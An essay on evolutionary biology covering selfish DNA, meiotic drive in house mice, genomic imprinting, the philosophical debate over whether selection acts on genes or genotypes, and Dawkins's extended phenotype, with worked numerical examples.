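Natural selection among animals is slow to remove selfish DNA. Orgel and Crick considered a useless sequence of 1,000 units in a genome of a billion. If the harm is proportional to the extra length, the sequence lowers fitness by one part in a million, and selection would need several million generations to eliminate it. They compared selfish DNA to a parasite that does its host little harm.

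Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza reached the same view independently. In a passage that White (2012) reprints in *Quote of the day*, they argued that cells are themselves environments in which DNA can replicate, mutate and evolve. If a sequence has features that help it survive there, biologists don't need to find a benefit to the organism to explain why the sequence exists.

Orgel and Crick assumed for the sake of argument that most DNA in higher organisms is little better than junk, and admitted that the evidence suggested this but didn't prove it. They expected organisms to find uses for some selfish sequences, for instance as switches for other genes, but thought it would be "folly" to hunt obsessively for a function in every case. In December 1980, Orgel, Crick and Sapienza clarified that by "phenotype" they had meant the organism's phenotype, since parasitic DNA has effects of its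 own within the genome.

The idea of selfish genetic elements was controversial at first and is now in textbooks. According to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026), sequences that copy or move themselves around the genome are the largest component of many genomes. Most are parasitic, though some now do essential work for their hosts.

### Meiotic drive

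Other selfish elements do a great deal of harm. An animal with two different alleles at a locus normally passes each to half its offspring through meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs. A meiotic driver is a piece of DNA that gets into more than half the offspring.

The best-known driver is the t-haplotype of house mice, a long block of genes on chromosome 17. Parts of the block are inverted, which stops it from swapping segments with the normal chromosome, so mice inherit it whole. Williams defined a gene as a piece of chromosome that lasts over many generations, so the entire block could count as one gene.

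A male with one copy of t makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* explains that t acts as both a poison and its antidote. The poison damages the tails of sperm that lack t, while the antidote protects sperm that carry t, so the sperm with t usually reach the egg first. In laboratory crosses for *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, 89.7 per cent of 175 pups inherited t from a father with one copy. When the mother had the copy, 51.8 per cent of 203 pups inherited it, about what chance would produce.

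A little arithmetic shows how much harm a driver can do and still spread. Suppose that the population is stable, so an ordinary animal leaves two offspring on average. A rare ordinary allele goes to half of them, which makes one copy, and it neither spreads nor declines. Now suppose that a driver goes to a share k of its carrier's offspring but lowers the number of offspring by a fraction s. The carrier leaves 2(1 − s) offspring, of which a share k have the driver, so the driver spreads if

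2k(1 − s) > 1

Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, credit an equivalent result to the biologist Egbert Leigh. If k is 0.9 and s is 0.3, the left side is 1.26, so the driver becomes 26 per cent more common each generation while it is rare, even though every carrier loses 30 per cent of its offspring. With k at 0.9, the driver would spread as long as carriers lost less than about 44 per cent of their offspring.

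This version of the condition assumes that the driver works in both sexes, but t works only in males. Half the copies of a rare allele are in females, where k is one-half, so for t the condition becomes (k + ½)(1 − s) > 1. With the same numbers the left side is 0.98, and t would slowly disappear. It can spread in real mice because it mainly harms mice with two copies, which die as embryos or are sterile, depending on the variant. While t is rare, hardly any mouse inherits two copies.

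As t becomes more common, more embryos die. In a simple model, a variant kills every embryo with two copies, and two-thirds of adults have one copy and breed as well as the others. If k is 0.9, t is in 60 per cent of the successful sperm and a third of the eggs, so a fifth of all embryos get two copies and die. Two-thirds of the survivors have one copy, the same share as among their parents. Selection therefore keeps the model population at a point where it loses a fifth of its embryos, with no benefit to any mouse.

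Presgraves and colleagues report that between none and about 30 per cent of mice in real populations carry t. One reason t is not more common is that females often mate with several males, and a male carrier, with half his sperm disabled, tends to lose the competition to fertilise the eggs. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, a study of 682 litters, found no sign that selection favoured multiple mating, even though it could protect female carriers, which lose about 40 per cent of a litter when they mate only with another carrier. Matings between two carriers may have been too rare for the study to detect such selection.

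Carriers of t may also behave differently. Runge and Lindholm (2021), in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, found that carriers were more likely than other mice to leave their population. Leaving could benefit t by taking males away from crowded places where females have many mates. However, Runge and Lindholm did not find that crowding made the difference larger, so this explanation is still uncertain.

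### Genomic imprinting

Two copies of a gene can also come into conflict when meiosis is fair. In mammals and flowering plants, a few hundred genes are "imprinted", meaning that each copy's activity depends on which parent it came from. Chemical marks made in the sperm or the egg can silence one copy and leave the other active.

The biologist David Haig explained imprinting with Hamilton's reasoning about relatives. Suppose a fetus could take extra food from its mother, raising its chance of surviving by 10 percentage points but leaving her with 0.3 fewer later offspring. A gene the fetus got from its mother has an even chance of being in each later offspring. On average, taking the food gains that gene 0.1 copies and loses it 0.15, so selection favours restraint. A gene the fetus got from its father gains the same 0.1 and, if other males will father the later offspring, loses nothing.

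An allele that promotes growth when inherited from the father and is silent when inherited from the mother can therefore do better than one that always acts the same way. In mice, for example, the growth gene *Igf2* is active in the fetus mostly when it comes from the father. If the same male were sure to father all of a female's litters, both copies would stand to lose 0.15 and the conflict would disappear.

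The two copies might even have the same DNA sequence, which makes it awkward to describe the conflict as one between alleles. Gardner and Úbeda (2017), in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, treat genes as agents that come into conflict when their inclusive fitness interests differ. They use "gene" to mean a physical piece of DNA or RNA in a particular body, rather than a version that many bodies share. A gene's "interests" refer only to which effects would leave more copies.

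### The paradox of the organism

A mouse's genes can poison its sperm and pull its growth in opposite directions, so it is surprising that mice work as well as they do. A body contains many potentially rival genes, yet its parts act as if working towards one end. Dawkins called this the paradox of the organism.

Fair meiosis is a large part of why an organism's genes cooperate. An allele that always has a one-half chance of entering each offspring can't do better by disabling its partner. It can spread only by helping its carriers, or their relatives, to leave more offspring, and most of the other genes in the body gain from that too. *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)* (Zanders and Malik, 2015) quotes the geneticist James Crow, who compared Mendelian inheritance to a well-designed experiment that tests genes fairly in many combinations, and added that it is in constant danger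 from cheats.

Dawkins also stressed that most animals begin life as a single cell. All the cells of a body descend from that fertilised egg, so they share the same genes apart from new mutations. In Hamilton's terms, their relatedness is 1. A skin cell that dies without descendants loses nothing in evolutionary terms if it helps the same body's sperm or eggs. Starting from a single cell also limits how far a mutant cell line can spread. If animals reproduced by breaking off large lumps of tissue, a line of fast-dividing mutant cells could pass from parent to offspring along with normal cells and take up more of the body each generation. When every body starts from one cell, a cancer nearly always dies with its host.

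The bottleneck doesn't stop t, however. A mouse that inherits t has it in every cell, so the cells don't differ and there is no conflict between them. The conflict is between two chromosomes in the same cell that separate at meiosis. So the bottleneck explains why cells cooperate, but genes cooperate because meiosis is fair, and we still need to know what keeps it mostly fair.

### The parliament of genes

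Leigh proposed an answer in 1971. A selfish element usually lowers the organism's fitness, so most of the other genes leave fewer copies. A mutation in any of them that suppresses the element can therefore spread. Because these genes far outnumber the selfish element, suppressors should arise often. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament, in which the majority defeats a small "cabal".

In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, for example, a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* disables sperm that have a Y chromosome, so males with an active *Dox* have more than 80 per cent daughters. This helps the X, which fathers pass only to daughters. But if a population has four females for every male, the average male has four times as many offspring as the average female, because every fly has one father and one mother. A gene on a non-sex chromosome then leaves more copies if it ends up in sons.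 *Nmy*, a modified copy of *Dox* on one of these chromosomes, produces small molecules that silence *Dox* and restore the balance between sons and daughters. Presgraves and colleagues note that biologists rarely see *Dox* distort the sex ratio, because *Nmy* suppresses it.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested Leigh's argument with mathematical models and simulations of "trait distorters", which gain by pushing some trait, such as the sex ratio, away from the value that is best for the individual. A suppressor also reduces the organism's fitness, so it spreads only if it does less harm than the distortion. If suppression reduces fitness by 1 per cent, a distorter that reduces it by half a per cent will survive but do little damage, while one that reduces it by 5 per cent will trigger the spread of a suppressor. Selection tends to make unsuppressed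 distorters stronger, so weak ones often become harmful enough to be suppressed.

In a further model, new distorters keep arising, and each does its damage until a suppressor turns up. Let θ be the share of the genome that would gain from the distortion. If new distorters and suppressors are equally likely to arise at any given locus, and both spread quickly once they arise, a distorter is active for about

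θ / (1 − θ)

of the time. For genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters in human females, Scott and West put θ at about 0.04, which gives 1/24. For example, a new distorter might arise every 2,400 generations and meet its suppressor after 100. The result doesn't depend on the size of the genome, because a bigger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

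The evidence from fruit flies fits fairly well. In wild *D. simulans*, populations with stronger distortion of the sex ratio also have stronger suppression, and in experiments with two species, suppression evolved when a driver was present. Crosses between species can produce very uneven sex ratios, apparently because they separate old distorters from the genes that suppressed them.

But the models leave out drivers that gain without altering one of the organism's traits. Scott and West give the example of a driver that disrupts rival sperm in another fruit fly, much as the t-haplotype does. They argue that reducing the harm it causes would benefit the whole genome, including the driver's own genes. This is true, but it doesn't ensure that the harm goes away. The t-haplotype has probably existed for at least one and a half million years, and it still kills embryos. *The wtf meiotic driver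 gene family has unexpectedly persisted* traces another family of drivers back more than 100 million years.

Madgwick and Wolf suggest that some drivers survive because of when they kill. In their models, a driver is hardest to suppress if it acts between the two cells that the first division of meiosis produces, before those cells divide again. They don't yet have evidence that the oldest drivers work this way.

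Conflict can also leave everyone worse off. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* models two parties that have different best values for some traits and keep evolving in response to each other. Those traits can end up outside the range between the two best values, and the conflict can also affect traits on which the parties agree. A parliament of genes that usually wins may therefore still end up much worse off than it would have been without the conflict.

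### When an organism can count as an agent

Biologists who study behaviour often ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness, then check whether it behaves roughly that way. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify this method mathematically by proving links between equations for changes in gene frequencies and equations for an agent that chooses the best available option. For instance, if every individual already has the best available trait, selection has no differences in fitness to act on. But Grafen's proofs assume fair meiosis. With a driver such as t, gene frequencies can change even if every individual has the same number of offspring.

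Gardner and Welch, in *A formal theory of the selfish gene*, assigned agency to genes instead. They began with Dawkins's question, "what is a single selfish gene trying to do?", and answered that it behaves as if it were maximising its own inclusive fitness. This description covers drivers and imprinted genes as well as ordinary ones. It is less convenient for explaining why a deer runs from a wolf, since thousands of genes affect the deer's legs and nerves and nearly all of them gain from its escape.

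In *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, Ågren and Patten (2022) describe the philosopher Samir Okasha's view that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its parts all work towards the same goal. A mouse with t doesn't fully meet this condition. But t gains as much as any other gene when the mouse escapes from a cat, because a dead mouse makes no sperm, with or without t. So we can treat the mouse as one agent when we study how it avoids cats, but not when we study how it makes sperm.

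This suggests that unity is a matter of degree and depends on the trait. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) take a similar view in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*. They distinguish elements that distort transmission from elements that distort traits, and argue that the organism can usually remain the main fitness-maximising agent, because selfish elements often share its interests and it has ways of suppressing them when they don't. They also want biologists to measure how much conflict an organism contains, since without such measurements nobody can say how unified a mouse with t is.

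Schenkel, Patten and Ågren, in *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements*, show that mating systems and population structure can also weaken or remove the limits on selfish elements. One factor they consider is reproductive compensation, in which a parent that loses some young early raises more of the others. A driver that kills embryos then reduces its carriers' surviving offspring by less than the number of embryos it kills.

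Contributors to *The Paradox of the Organism*, a 2025 book edited by Ågren and Patten, disagree about whether the paradox is real. According to Publishers Weekly's 2025 review, one evolutionary biologist argues in the book that "conflict" between levels is only a metaphor, and that we should regard selfish parts such as cancers as separate from the organism. That would dissolve the paradox too easily, because if anything that works against the rest of the body doesn't count as part of it, every organism has unity of purpose by definition. Scott and West run a smaller risk of the same kind when they define the individual's interest as that of the majority of its genes. But they still have to show that real traits stay close to what suits the majority, and they could have found otherwise.

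This talk of agents is an "as-if" description. Dawkins wrote in 1976 that we "must not think of genes as conscious, purposeful agents", and that he used the language of purpose as shorthand for facts about which genes become common. The geneticist Brian Charlesworth still objected, in a review of a book on genetic conflict, that genes don't "want" anything. Ågren and Patten defend the language as long as biologists can translate it into equations. Their best example is imprinting, where Haig found the conflict by asking what each copy of a gene would gain. Population geneticists later confirmed with explicit models that imprinting can evolve because of this conflict.

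Like the formula for the fast deer, these equations have no term for what an animal wants. A biologist could use them to show that leaving a crowded barn helps t to spread, whether the mouse leaves to find food, to avoid a fight or because it is restless.

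## Is genic selection a cause or a way of keeping accounts? The dispute from 1982

An equation can correctly predict how fast an allele will spread without identifying what makes it spread. Suppose a deer chromosome carries an allele for speed and, right beside it, a neutral allele, which has no effect. Recombination rarely separates alleles this close together, so fawns that inherit one usually inherit the other. Carriers of the neutral allele therefore leave more offspring than other deer, and the neutral allele becomes more common. Its carriers' average success correctly predicts this increase, even though the allele for speed causes it.

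Nobody disputes that case, but since about 1980 philosophers and biologists have argued over whether gene-level numbers can be similarly misleading about alleles that do have effects. They disagree about genic selection, the claim that natural selection is always, or nearly always, selection for or against single genes. Critics think that selection usually acts on organisms or combinations of genes, and that changes in allele frequency are only a record of the results.

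### Williams's averages

George Williams defended genic selection in 1966 with an argument about averages. An allele's effect can depend on the climate, the sex of its carrier and every other gene in the body. But one can always average the fitness of its carriers, so every allele has a mean effect on fitness. Fisher had already averaged in this way, and Dawkins's rowing analogy relies on the same idea. Williams concluded that biologists can describe all selection as selection on single genes, since alleles with higher means replace alleles with lower ones.

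Take a locus with two alleles, A and a. An individual has one of three genotypes there: AA, Aa or aa. Call their fitnesses w_AA, w_Aa and w_aa, and let p be A's share of all the copies in the population. If animals mate at random, a copy of A has a chance p of sitting opposite another A and a chance 1 − p of sitting opposite an a. The average fitnesses of the two alleles are therefore

w_A = p·w_AA + (1 − p)·w_Aa

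w_a = p·w_Aa + (1 − p)·w_aa

and A's share in the next generation is

p′ = p·w_A / (p·w_A + (1 − p)·w_a)

This is the formula for the fast deer, with the two averages in place of w and v. Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about whether w_A and w_a measure causes.

### The sickle-cell case

Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin replied to Williams in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982). Their main example was sickle-cell anaemia. Let A be the usual allele for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and let a be the sickle allele. People with two sickle alleles have severe anaemia, and without modern medicine most of them die young. People with one of each have little or no anaemia and resist malaria well. People with two usual alleles have neither the anaemia nor the protection.

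Suppose that in a malarial region the fitnesses are 0.9 for AA, 1 for Aa and 0.2 for aa. Allele frequencies stop changing when the two averages are equal:

0.9p + (1 − p) = p + 0.2(1 − p)

1 − 0.1p = 0.2 + 0.8p

p = 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889

At this point w_A is 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.111, or about 0.911, and w_a is 0.889 + 0.2 × 0.111, also about 0.911. The population tends to return to this point after a disturbance. If A's share falls to 0.5, the averages are 0.95 for A and 0.6 for a, so A spreads. If it rises to 0.99, the averages are 0.901 for A and 0.992 for a, so a spreads.

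If we treat fitness as the chance of surviving to adulthood, 8,100 births at the equilibrium turn out like this:

| Genotype | Born | Survive | Die |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 6,400 | 5,760 | 640 |
| Aa | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| aa | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The children are born with 14,400 copies of A, of which 13,120 survive, and 1,800 copies of a, of which 1,640 survive. Both alleles lose the same share of their copies, about 8.9 per cent. The gene-level numbers show no selection, although one child in eleven dies and a child's chances of survival depend heavily on genotype.

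Sober and Lewontin concluded that the fitnesses of the genotypes are causes, while the fitnesses of the alleles are artifacts, numbers that result from the process but don't drive it. They relied on a rule about selection *for* something. As Naftali Weinberger states it in *Is There an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?*, having the thing must be beneficial in every causally relevant context. The sickle allele, a, fails because it raises fitness from 0.9 to 1 when paired with A but lowers it from 1 to 0.2 when paired with another a. Having one of each allele passes because it gives higher fitness than having two copies of either.

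Sober and Lewontin accepted that gene-level models can predict the future state of a population, but objected to the models' "distortion of causal processes". The philosopher William Wimsatt had made a similar complaint in 1980, calling the gene-level account "bookkeeping" because it can record changes in a population correctly without explaining what caused them.

Averaging alone can't turn a fitness into an artifact, however, because the genotype fitnesses are averages too. The 0.9 for AA might arise because half of these children catch severe malaria and a fifth of those die. Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman (2008), in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation*, acknowledge that genotype fitnesses are usually averages of some kind. The 1982 argument therefore depends on the rule about contexts, which its best-known critics challenged.

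### Alleles as part of one another's environment

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended genic selection in *The Return of the Gene* (1988). They argued that selection often depends on context and that the other allele at the locus is just another part of an allele's environment.

They compared the alleles to strategies in the hawk–dove game, a standard model of animal fights. Hawks fight for food and doves give way. Suppose the food is worth 2 points and an injury takes away 4. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing, while two doves share the food and get 1 each. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, an average of −1. If half the animals are hawks, hawks and doves both average 0.5, and the proportions stay the same. Playing hawk is better than playing dove against a dove but worse against a hawk, so the strategy fails Sober and Lewontin's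 rule just as the sickle allele does. Yet biologists readily say that selection acts on the two strategies and keeps them in balance.

Sterelny and Kitcher therefore sorted the copies at the haemoglobin locus by their partners. Copies opposite a sickle allele (a) do better if they are A, since Aa has a fitness of 1 and aa only 0.2. Copies opposite an A do slightly worse if they are A, since AA has a fitness of 0.9 and Aa has 1. A has a uniform effect within each group, so one can describe the whole process as selection on alleles in two environments.

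Sterelny and Kitcher also argued that the rule would exclude textbook cases of selection. Dark peppered moths spread in industrial England because birds had trouble seeing them on sooty trees, but dark moths are easier to see on clean trees. If dark colour has to help in every relevant context, there was no selection for it in any population that lived among both kinds of tree. One could restrict the claim to moths in sooty woods, but even a sooty wood probably has some pale trunks. And if a biologist may divide moths by the trees they rest on, it is hard to see why Sterelny and Kitcher may not divide alleles by the alleles they are paired with.

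I think this defeats the rule as a general test for selection, but the comparison with hawks and doves is weaker than it looks.

 

A fight can injure a hawk and spare a dove because they have separate bodies, but the two alleles in a child live or die together. When malaria kills an AA child, it removes both copies. An allele's partner is therefore more like a crewmate than an opponent. The partner can still be counted as part of the allele's environment, so Sterelny and Kitcher's description isn't false. But it is natural to say that selection by malaria acts on the child, because the child's two alleles share one fate.

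Sterelny and Kitcher were pluralists, who held that a selection process often has several equally adequate descriptions, including at least one in which genes are the causes. In 1990 they and the philosopher Kenneth Waters called the search for the real unit of selection "muddled metaphysics". Sterelny and Kitcher also denied that there are any "targets of selection", though Waters seems to have disagreed, since he wrote of selection as a force that acts on a target.

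### What the averages leave out

Pluralism is harder to defend if the gene-level description consists only of the two alleles' average fitnesses. As Weinberger points out, we can work out the allele fitnesses from the genotype fitnesses and the allele frequencies, but we can't work backwards. At every possible frequency, different sets of genotype fitnesses can produce the same allele fitnesses.

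Two invented populations illustrate this. In one, heterozygotes (Aa) always have a fitness of 1, and both homozygotes (AA and aa) always have a fitness of 0.5. In the other, heterozygotes are never the fittest, but carrying whichever allele is rarer is an advantage. The fitnesses are relative, so they can exceed 1.

| Share of A | AA, Aa, aa if heterozygotes do best | AA, Aa, aa if rarity helps | Average for A | Average for a |
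|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 1.14, 0.84, 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.54, 0.84, 1.14 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With random mating, the alleles have the same average fitnesses in both populations and follow the same path to a frequency of one-half. At that point, heterozygotes in the first population are still twice as fit as homozygotes, while all genotypes in the second are equally fit. Someone who tracked only the alleles could predict their frequencies in both populations without learning which kind of selection was at work. Weinberger cites a real example from the geneticists Naoyuki Takahata and Masatoshi Nei, whose allele-level model fits either heterozygote advantage or genotype fitnesses that change with frequency.

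This is a strong objection to Williams, who thought the averages were enough. It is weaker against Sterelny and Kitcher, because they record how well each allele does when paired with each possible partner allele. These figures distinguish the two populations, but they are the same numbers that other biologists call genotype fitnesses.

### Lloyd's objection

Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, argued that the pluralists had not produced a separate gene-level account. In her view, they had taken facts about interactors, Hull's term for things that interact with their environment as wholes, and renamed them as facts about the environments of genes.

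Her main example is the t-haplotype of house mice, the selfish element that gets into most of a male carrier's successful sperm. Around 1960, Lewontin and the geneticist Leslie Dunn found that t was rarer in wild populations than they expected, even after allowing for its advantage in sperm and for the sterility of males with two copies. House mice breed in small groups, so Lewontin and Dunn considered what happens when every male in a group is sterile. If a fifth of males are sterile, one in 25 groups with two males will have no fertile male, but only about one in ten million groups with ten males will have none. A group without a fertile male dies out, along with its females' copies of t. Lewontin and Dunn's model therefore had selection at three levels, among alleles, mice and groups.

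In 1991 Waters explained how to redescribe this case at the level of genes. The environment of each copy of the normal allele depends on whether its partner is t, whether it is in a male, and what sort of group the mouse lives in. The allele has a certain fitness in each environment, and its overall fitness is the average, weighted by how common each environment is.

Lloyd asked how Waters knew to include the groups. Nothing about the normal allele suggests that the number of fertile males nearby will matter. Waters could include them because Lewontin and Dunn had already discovered that groups die out, and he agreed that a genic selectionist has to investigate this as much as a group selectionist does. Sterelny and Kitcher also borrowed a test that the philosopher Robert Brandon had devised for finding interactors. By this test, an organism's traits "screen off" its genes if, once we know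 the traits, learning the genes doesn't improve our prediction of how well it will reproduce. Lloyd concluded that the pluralists had taken sides in a debate they had dismissed as a waste of time.

She is right that pluralism doesn't make this debate pointless. Whether groups of mice die out for lack of fertile males is a fact about mice, and a gene-level model that omits it will give the wrong frequency for t. It's less clear that gene-level causes are unreal because gene-level models borrow such facts. The order in which we learn things need not match the order of causes. We can find out how fast the molecules in a gas are moving by reading a thermometer, but the molecules still cause the pressure on the walls of the container.

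Another of Lloyd's arguments, which she credits to Lewontin, doesn't depend on how anyone discovered the facts. To predict allele frequencies for more than one generation, a model has to include how often each allele is paired with each of its possible partners. We can calculate this from the allele frequencies only if mating is random. Lloyd and colleagues give the example of self-fertilising organisms, such as some plants. Without selection, their allele frequencies stay the same, but the share of heterozygotes halves every generation, because half the offspring of an Aa parent are AA or aa.

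The way alleles are paired can have a large effect on their fitness. A self-fertilising plant could have the genotype fitnesses of the sickle-cell example and an A share of 0.889. If its ancestors had mated at random, both alleles would have an average fitness of 0.911. If they had fertilised themselves for so long that almost no heterozygotes remained, A would average about 0.9 and a about 0.2. The allele frequencies and genotype fitnesses are the same in both cases.

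Genotypes aren't sufficient on their own either, because nobody can calculate the next generation of genotypes without knowing whether meiosis is fair, which is a fact about how alleles get into sperm and eggs. If the number of offspring depends on which mother mates with which father, the model must also include facts about couples. Lloyd and colleagues distinguish six kinds of description, covering both traits and genes at three levels (single organisms, mating pairs, and sperm and eggs), and argue that a complete model has to move between them in every generation. This is a good argument against treating genes as the one fundamental level, and an equally good one against treating genotypes that way, which Lloyd does not try to do. She favours a different pluralism, in which biologists need several levels together and can't choose just one.

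### Whether the models make different predictions

Until 2006 nearly everyone in this dispute assumed that the allele and genotype models predicted the same changes. Brandon and Nijhout (2006) tried to end the argument by showing that the predictions differ. In the subtitle of their paper, *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection*, they called it "A (Decisive) Refutation of Genic Selectionism". If the allele model made false predictions, critics could reject it without a theory of causation.

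Brandon and Nijhout used a case in which Aa has a fitness of 1 and both AA and aa have a fitness of 1 − s, with s = 0.5. The equilibrium frequency of A is then p = 0.5. In a genotype model, selection is as strong at this equilibrium as at any other frequency, because heterozygotes are still twice as fit as homozygotes. An allele model shows no selection there, because the two alleles have the same average fitness. Brandon and Nijhout accepted that the models make the same predictions if chance plays no part. But in a finite population, allele frequencies also change by chance (drift), and they argued that the models' predictions then differ.

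Their argument used a rule of thumb for comparing selection with drift. In a population of effective size N, they counted selection as dominant if 4Ns is at least 10 and drift as dominant if it is 0.1 or less. With 100 animals and s at 0.5, 4Ns is 200, so selection easily dominates. For the allele model, they replaced s with the difference between the alleles' averages, as a share of a's average:

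s* = s(2p − 1) / (1 + ps − s)

At p = 0.5, s* is zero and so is 4Ns*. Brandon and Nijhout concluded that the allele model must therefore predict that drift will dominate and that the population will tend to move away from the equilibrium, whereas selection actually holds it there.

Weinberger replied that they had changed the quantity without converting the threshold. Suppose we call Sara much faster than Mike if she runs at least one kilometre per hour faster. If we switch to miles, the threshold has to become 0.62 miles per hour. Someone who kept it at one might find that Sara was "much faster" in kilometres but not in miles, though both descriptions would predict the same race.

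In a population of 100, selection dominates in the genotype model if s is at least 0.025. When A's share, p, is 0.51, that s corresponds to an s* of about 0.0005, which is therefore the right threshold for s*. The actual s* is 0.013, far above the threshold, so selection dominates in both models. Without this conversion, Brandon and Nijhout's rule gives a 4Ns* of 5.3, which would mean that neither selection nor drift dominates.

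At exactly p = 0.5, s* is zero whatever the value of s, so it can't be used to compare selection with drift. But the allele model still predicts that selection will pull the population back towards this equilibrium if chance moves it away. If chance raises A's share to 0.535, for example, the average fitnesses become 0.7325 for A and 0.7675 for a, and A's expected share in the next generation is 0.523.

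Weinberger's reply succeeds against the argument as Brandon and Nijhout made it, but an extreme case that they set aside is harder for a simple allele model to handle. If s is 1, only heterozygotes survive. Each has one A and one a, so A's share among the survivors is always exactly one-half. A model that treated each copy's survival as a separate event would predict some random variation in that share. A genic selectionist can avoid the mistake by adding that paired copies live or die together, but this is again a fact about organisms.

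Weinberger did not defend genic selection. He thought the older objection was better, because the genotype model contains more information and a gene-level model can fail to distinguish very different biological processes. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), Samir Okasha agreed that genic selectionists can't give an adequate causal account of some selection processes, but denied that heterozygote advantage is a clear example. Sober seems to have moved in a similar direction, since in 1994 he and Wilson treated both models of heterozygote advantage as descriptions of selection among individual organisms.

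Okasha also distinguished the gene's-eye view, a perspective biologists can take on almost any case of selection, from genic selection, a process in which alleles within one organism compete. The t-haplotype is an example of genic selection because, in a male with one copy, it disables the sperm that carry its rival. The sickle allele has no such advantage over its partner, so we can describe its spread from the gene's perspective without calling it competition between genes within a body. This distinction makes the dispute much less contentious, and it lets Okasha think well of *The Selfish Gene*, as he still did in his 2026 lecture, without accepting that all selection is selection on single genes.

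### Causes and changed conditions

We can test whether a model has captured the causes by checking what it predicts when something changes. If a public-health campaign eliminated malaria from the region in the sickle-cell example, AA children would survive as often as Aa children. A's average fitness would rise from 0.911 to 1, while a's would stay at 0.911, so the sickle allele would start to decline. A biologist could predict this from knowing that a single sickle allele protects against malaria, but not from knowing only that the two averages had been equal for centuries.

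Sterelny and Kitcher could have predicted it too, if their list of environments included malaria as well as the partner allele, so the case doesn't show that organisms are the true causes and genes are not. It does show that a model can be right about allele frequencies while conditions stay the same and still lack the information needed to predict what happens when they change. More data on allele frequencies from the same malarial region wouldn't supply that information. Someone had to compare the blood and survival of children with different genotypes.

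## The extended phenotype and the boundaries of the organism, from 1982

Many genes have effects beyond the body that carries them, and in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) Dawkins argued that biologists have no good reason to count only the effects within it. He defined a gene's extended phenotype as all its effects that influence its own copying, wherever they occur. He wrote the book for professional biologists and came to see it as his main contribution to evolutionary theory. He didn't think an experiment could prove his outlook as a whole right, because he was offering a new way of looking at familiar facts. But his outlook leads to claims about particular genes, some of which biologists have since tested.

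### Stones, snails and cuckoos

Dawkins started with things that animals make, such as the tube of a caddis fly larva. The larva lives in a stream and builds the tube around itself from small stones or bits of leaf, which it sticks together with silk. The tube protects the larva much as a shell protects a snail. Suppose that some larvae inherit an allele that makes them pick dark stones, and that fish have trouble spotting dark tubes. Geneticists would call this an allele for choosing dark stones, and Dawkins thought they could equally call it an allele for dark tubes. An allele for brown eyes also works through a long chain of causes that begins with a protein, and the tube only adds a few more links to such a chain.

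Dawkins then turned to parasites. Some snails infected with flukes, a kind of parasitic flatworm, have unusually thick shells. A thicker shell helps a snail survive but leaves it with less to put into eggs. If a snail with a normal shell has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the season and lays 100 eggs if it does, it averages 50 eggs. If a thick-shelled snail has a 70 per cent chance and lays 60, it averages 42, so selection on snail genes favours the normal shell. A fluke gets nothing from the snail's eggs and only needs its host to stay alive, so it does better in a thick-shelled snail. A fluke allele that thickened its host's shell could therefore spread, and Dawkins would call it a fluke gene for a snail's shell.

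A parasite can also influence its host from outside the host's body. A cuckoo chick begs to get food from a reed warbler, and cuckoo alleles that make the begging more effective get more food for their carriers. Flukes may affect snails through chemicals, while the chick uses sound and the sight of its open mouth, but Dawkins didn't think this difference mattered, and he counted the warbler's feeding trips as part of the cuckoo's phenotype.

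### The central theorem

Dawkins's "central theorem" of the extended phenotype is that animals tend to behave in ways that best preserve the genes for that behaviour, even when those genes are in another organism. If he is right, an animal's behaviour doesn't necessarily serve the genes in its own body. A warbler feeding a cuckoo, for example, is serving the cuckoo's genes.

"Theorem" is too strong a word for this, because it doesn't specify what happens when several genes affect the same behaviour and would benefit from different versions of it. For example, warbler alleles for responding to begging are genes "for" the feeding trips as much as cuckoo alleles for begging are, but the warbler alleles lose out when the trips feed a cuckoo.

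The outcome depends partly on how strongly selection acts on cuckoos and on warblers. Every ancestor of a living cuckoo fooled its foster parents, while many of a warbler's ancestors never had a cuckoo in the nest. If cuckoos get into 4 per cent of nests, an allele that makes warblers throw out suspicious eggs can save at most 4 per cent of broods. The allele will decline if it also makes warblers lose 5 per cent of broods by mistaking their own eggs for a cuckoo's. Natural selection can therefore leave warblers vulnerable to cuckoos for a long time.

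Parasites and hosts don't always conflict. Dawkins had argued that genes in one body cooperate because they share a route into the next generation, and the same reasoning applies to genes in different bodies. A fluke and its snail host don't share a route, because the fluke's young leave the snail separately from the snail's own young. But a bacterium that can reach new hosts only inside its host's eggs gains whenever the host lays more of them, so its genes and the host's mostly benefit from the same things. They may still conflict over sons, since sperm are too small to carry the bacterium, and some bacteria of this kind kill male embryos. To find out whose genes a behaviour serves, a biologist therefore has to ask how each set of genes leaves the body as well as which body it is in.

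### Which effects count

Almost everything an animal does changes its surroundings, so the extended phenotype needs a limit. Dawkins counted an effect only if it varies with the alleles at some locus and that variation affects how often those alleles get copied. A beaver with an allele for big feet leaves big tracks in the mud. The tracks vary with the allele but don't affect how often it gets copied, so they aren't part of the allele's extended phenotype.

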